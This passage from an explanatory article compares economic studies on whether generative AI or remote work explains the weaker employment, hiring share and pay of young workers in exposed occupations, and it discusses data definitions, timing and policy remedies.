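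Brynjolfsson and colleagues have another argument that AI is behind the weaker hiring. Using Anthropic's records, they separated occupations where people mostly have Claude do a task from those where people mostly use it for help. For each standard deviation increase in having Claude do the task, employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower. Using Claude for help had no clear link with their employment. Remote work could explain why young workers suffer more than older ones, but it doesn't obviously explain why their employment would depend on how people use Claude.

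### The same regression, opposite answers

Brynjolfsson and colleagues' main result is about the number of juniors, while Lambert and Schindler's is about the junior share of hiring. Suppose employers hire 100 receptionists a year, 90 of them juniors, and then cut back to 50, of whom 45 are juniors. The number of juniors hired has halved, but the junior share is still 90 percent, so only Brynjolfsson and colleagues would see a fall. The junior share is therefore a poor way to detect a collapse in hiring in occupations where nearly every post is junior. Deming notes that the share fell more in jobs such as law than in jobs such as reception work, which is what one would expect if the share missed a fall in junior hiring in reception work.

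That can't be the only reason, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues also ran Lambert and Schindler's regression on ADP's data, with the junior share of hires as the outcome. The table shows both sets of results by state and occupation, in percentage points per standard deviation.

| | Lambert and Schindler, 2023–25 against 2017–19 | ADP data, 2025 against 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | −1.34 | −1.06 |
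| Remote work alone | −1.69 | −0.32 |
| AI, remote work held constant | −0.41 | −1.52 |
| Remote work, AI held constant | −1.42 | +0.59 |

In the payroll data, only AI still has an effect when AI and remote work are considered together. Even when considered alone, remote work has no significant link with the junior share in 2025.

One likely reason is that the two datasets define "junior" differently. ADP's version uses age, while Lambert and Schindler's uses the level of the post and the worker's career history. A 45-year-old who takes an entry-level office job may be junior in their data but not in ADP's. If employers began filling entry-level posts with older people, the junior share would fall in ADP's data and stay flat in Lambert and Schindler's. Applying both definitions to the same hires would show how much of the disagreement this explains.

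The samples also differ, and neither is a random sample of employers. One covers four countries and uses online professional profiles, so it overrepresents office workers. The other covers only the United States and overrepresents large firms.

The ADP replication also has a weakness. In the joint regression, the AI estimate for 2018 is −0.59 and statistically significant. It should be near zero, because the baseline is 2019 and chatbots could not have affected hiring in either year. By 2022, most of which came before ChatGPT, the estimate was already −0.64. The further fall to −1.52 in 2025 is more interesting, but an estimate that moves by more than half a point without generative AI is a weak basis for ruling out remote work as an explanation.

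### Unemployment, pay and a national survey

Emanuel reports that, in the wider labour market, the unemployment rate among college graduates under 29 rose from 3.1 percent in 2017–19 to 3.7 percent in 2022–25, while the rate for more experienced graduates fell from 1.9 to 1.8 percent. Up to 2024, the whole increase among young graduates came from occupations that people can do remotely. In other occupations, the gap between young and older graduates widened in 2020 but soon closed again.

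From this comparison, Emanuel and her co-authors make a back-of-the-envelope estimate that remote work can explain 64 percent of the rise in young graduates' unemployment between 2017–19 and 2022–24. The rise was small, so this share is roughly 0.4 percentage points, or one young graduate in 250. The estimate also includes the effects of anything else that happened to young people in remote-capable jobs. The timing is more persuasive than the percentage, because the age gap in those jobs opened during the pandemic, well before AI was common at work, and stayed open. The gap also persisted when the researchers held AI exposure constant.

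Joshua Mask, an economist at Temple University, used timing more directly in the working paper *Same Occupations, Different Clocks*. Remote work spread in spring 2020 and ChatGPT arrived in late 2022, so for nearly three years new workers faced remote work without ChatGPT. In Current Population Survey data from 2012 to mid-2026, people who started work after 2020 in occupations where remote work is common earned about 1.8 percent less per hour than entrants in other occupations. AI exposure had no consistent negative effect.

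The result is about pay, which can fall even when employers are just as interested in young workers. Mask suggests that people may accept slightly lower pay because they save on commuting. On a salary of $50,000, the 2 percent fall in annual pay is $1,000, which is a believable yearly cost of commuting. Mask cannot rule out other explanations, such as lost schooling and higher interest rates. The study does show that something changed for new workers in these occupations before AI could have been responsible.

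The national survey evidence that most favours the AI explanation comes from Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*. They had language models rate each occupation's exposure at four stages, from the machine learning that preceded chatbots to the AI agents of 2026, and used the increase from the first stage to the last. Between the first halves of 2023 and 2026, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8 percent, relative to occupations that employ similar workers, for each standard deviation of that increase. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between the average office-support job and the average computing job.

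The same comparison for three-year periods that began in 2018 or 2019 and ended before ChatGPT found almost nothing. This is evidence against older trends as the explanation, and also against remote work, because most of those periods ended more than a year and a half after offices closed. Lambert and Schindler could answer that remote work began as an emergency arrangement, and that employers took until 2022 or 2023 to make it part of their hiring policy.

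Dominski and colleagues then added data on telework. Controlling for the *change* in each occupation's telework share made little difference, which is unsurprising because remote work changed little after 2023. Also controlling for the *level* is a stronger test, because the supposed harm comes from working apart year after year. This reduced the estimated decline by up to about half and made it less certain. AI may still have caused some of the decline that disappeared, because telework is also a marker of desk work, which tends to be more exposed to AI.

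Their results also suggest that the competing studies are partly describing different people. Young workers without a degree account for most of the decline they found, and the estimate for young graduates is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Office and administrative occupations contribute 42 percent of the decline, with customer service representatives the largest source, while computing and mathematical occupations contribute only 2 percent. Emanuel's explanation concerns graduates on teams that no longer sit together, which fits a junior software engineer better than a call centre worker. AI could therefore be the main problem for young clerks even if remote work is the main problem for young engineers.

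Unemployment did not rise among the young workers in Dominski and colleagues' study, but the unemployment figure would not include people who never got a first job in these occupations.

### Both causes, in sequence or together

Deming argues that first remote work and then AI harmed entry-level jobs. These jobs had combined routine tasks with an apprenticeship. Remote work made the apprenticeship harder and let employers recruit experienced people from farther away, so they had less reason to train beginners. AI then offered a cheap way to do the routine tasks.

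The dates fit this account fairly well. The junior share of hires in Lambert and Schindler's data was already about 5 points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out, and Deming cites an estimate that only 5.4 percent of US firms were using AI in early 2024. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accept that factors other than AI probably explain at least part of the early decline. When they control for firm-wide changes, the fall in young workers' employment in exposed occupations becomes significant only in 2024. Dominski and colleagues also find the largest declines at the end of their data, with a fall of 3 to 5 percent in three-year comparisons ending in 2025 and about 8 percent in those ending in 2026.

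Remote work could still explain the recent widening of the gap, even though it has been stable for years, because employment can keep falling long after hiring has stopped falling. Suppose everyone enters an occupation at 22, and employers permanently cut their intake by 20 percent at the start of 2023. After one year, only the 22-year-olds are fewer, so the 22-to-25 group is 5 percent smaller. It is 10 percent smaller after two years and 20 percent smaller after four. A single change in hiring in 2023 could therefore produce a gap that grew every year until the end of 2026.

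The two causes could also act at the same time and strengthen each other's effects. For the invented employer whose junior share of hires was 37.5 percent, remote work alone reduced the share by about 10 points. If AI makes a junior's current work worth $5,000 less a year, that alone reduces the share by about 4 points. Together they reduce it by 17.5 points, more than the sum of their separate effects, because a junior who already produces less for the employer also takes longer to become a senior.

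Lambert and Schindler's data show no sign so far that remote work and AI reinforce each other's effects. If they did, the junior share should have fallen by more than the sum of the separate effects in occupations highly exposed to both. It fell by less than that sum in one of their comparisons, and the difference was close to zero in the other three. However, their data end in 2025 and may miss the effects of the AI agents that employers began using more widely in 2026.

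The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If remote work is the main cause, Lambert and Schindler think employers can fix much of the problem with better management, and they cite a study in which one office day a month raised the productivity of remote workers. If AI is the main cause, more office days won't restore the value of the tasks that juniors used to do, and governments may have to consider measures such as wage subsidies.

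The next two years of data should help distinguish between the two explanations. If employers made a one-off change to their hiring after the pandemic, the gap in young workers' employment should stop growing by about 2027, once the people hired under the old policy have passed the age of 25. If the gap keeps growing after that while remote work stays at the same level, remote work will be a much less likely explanation.
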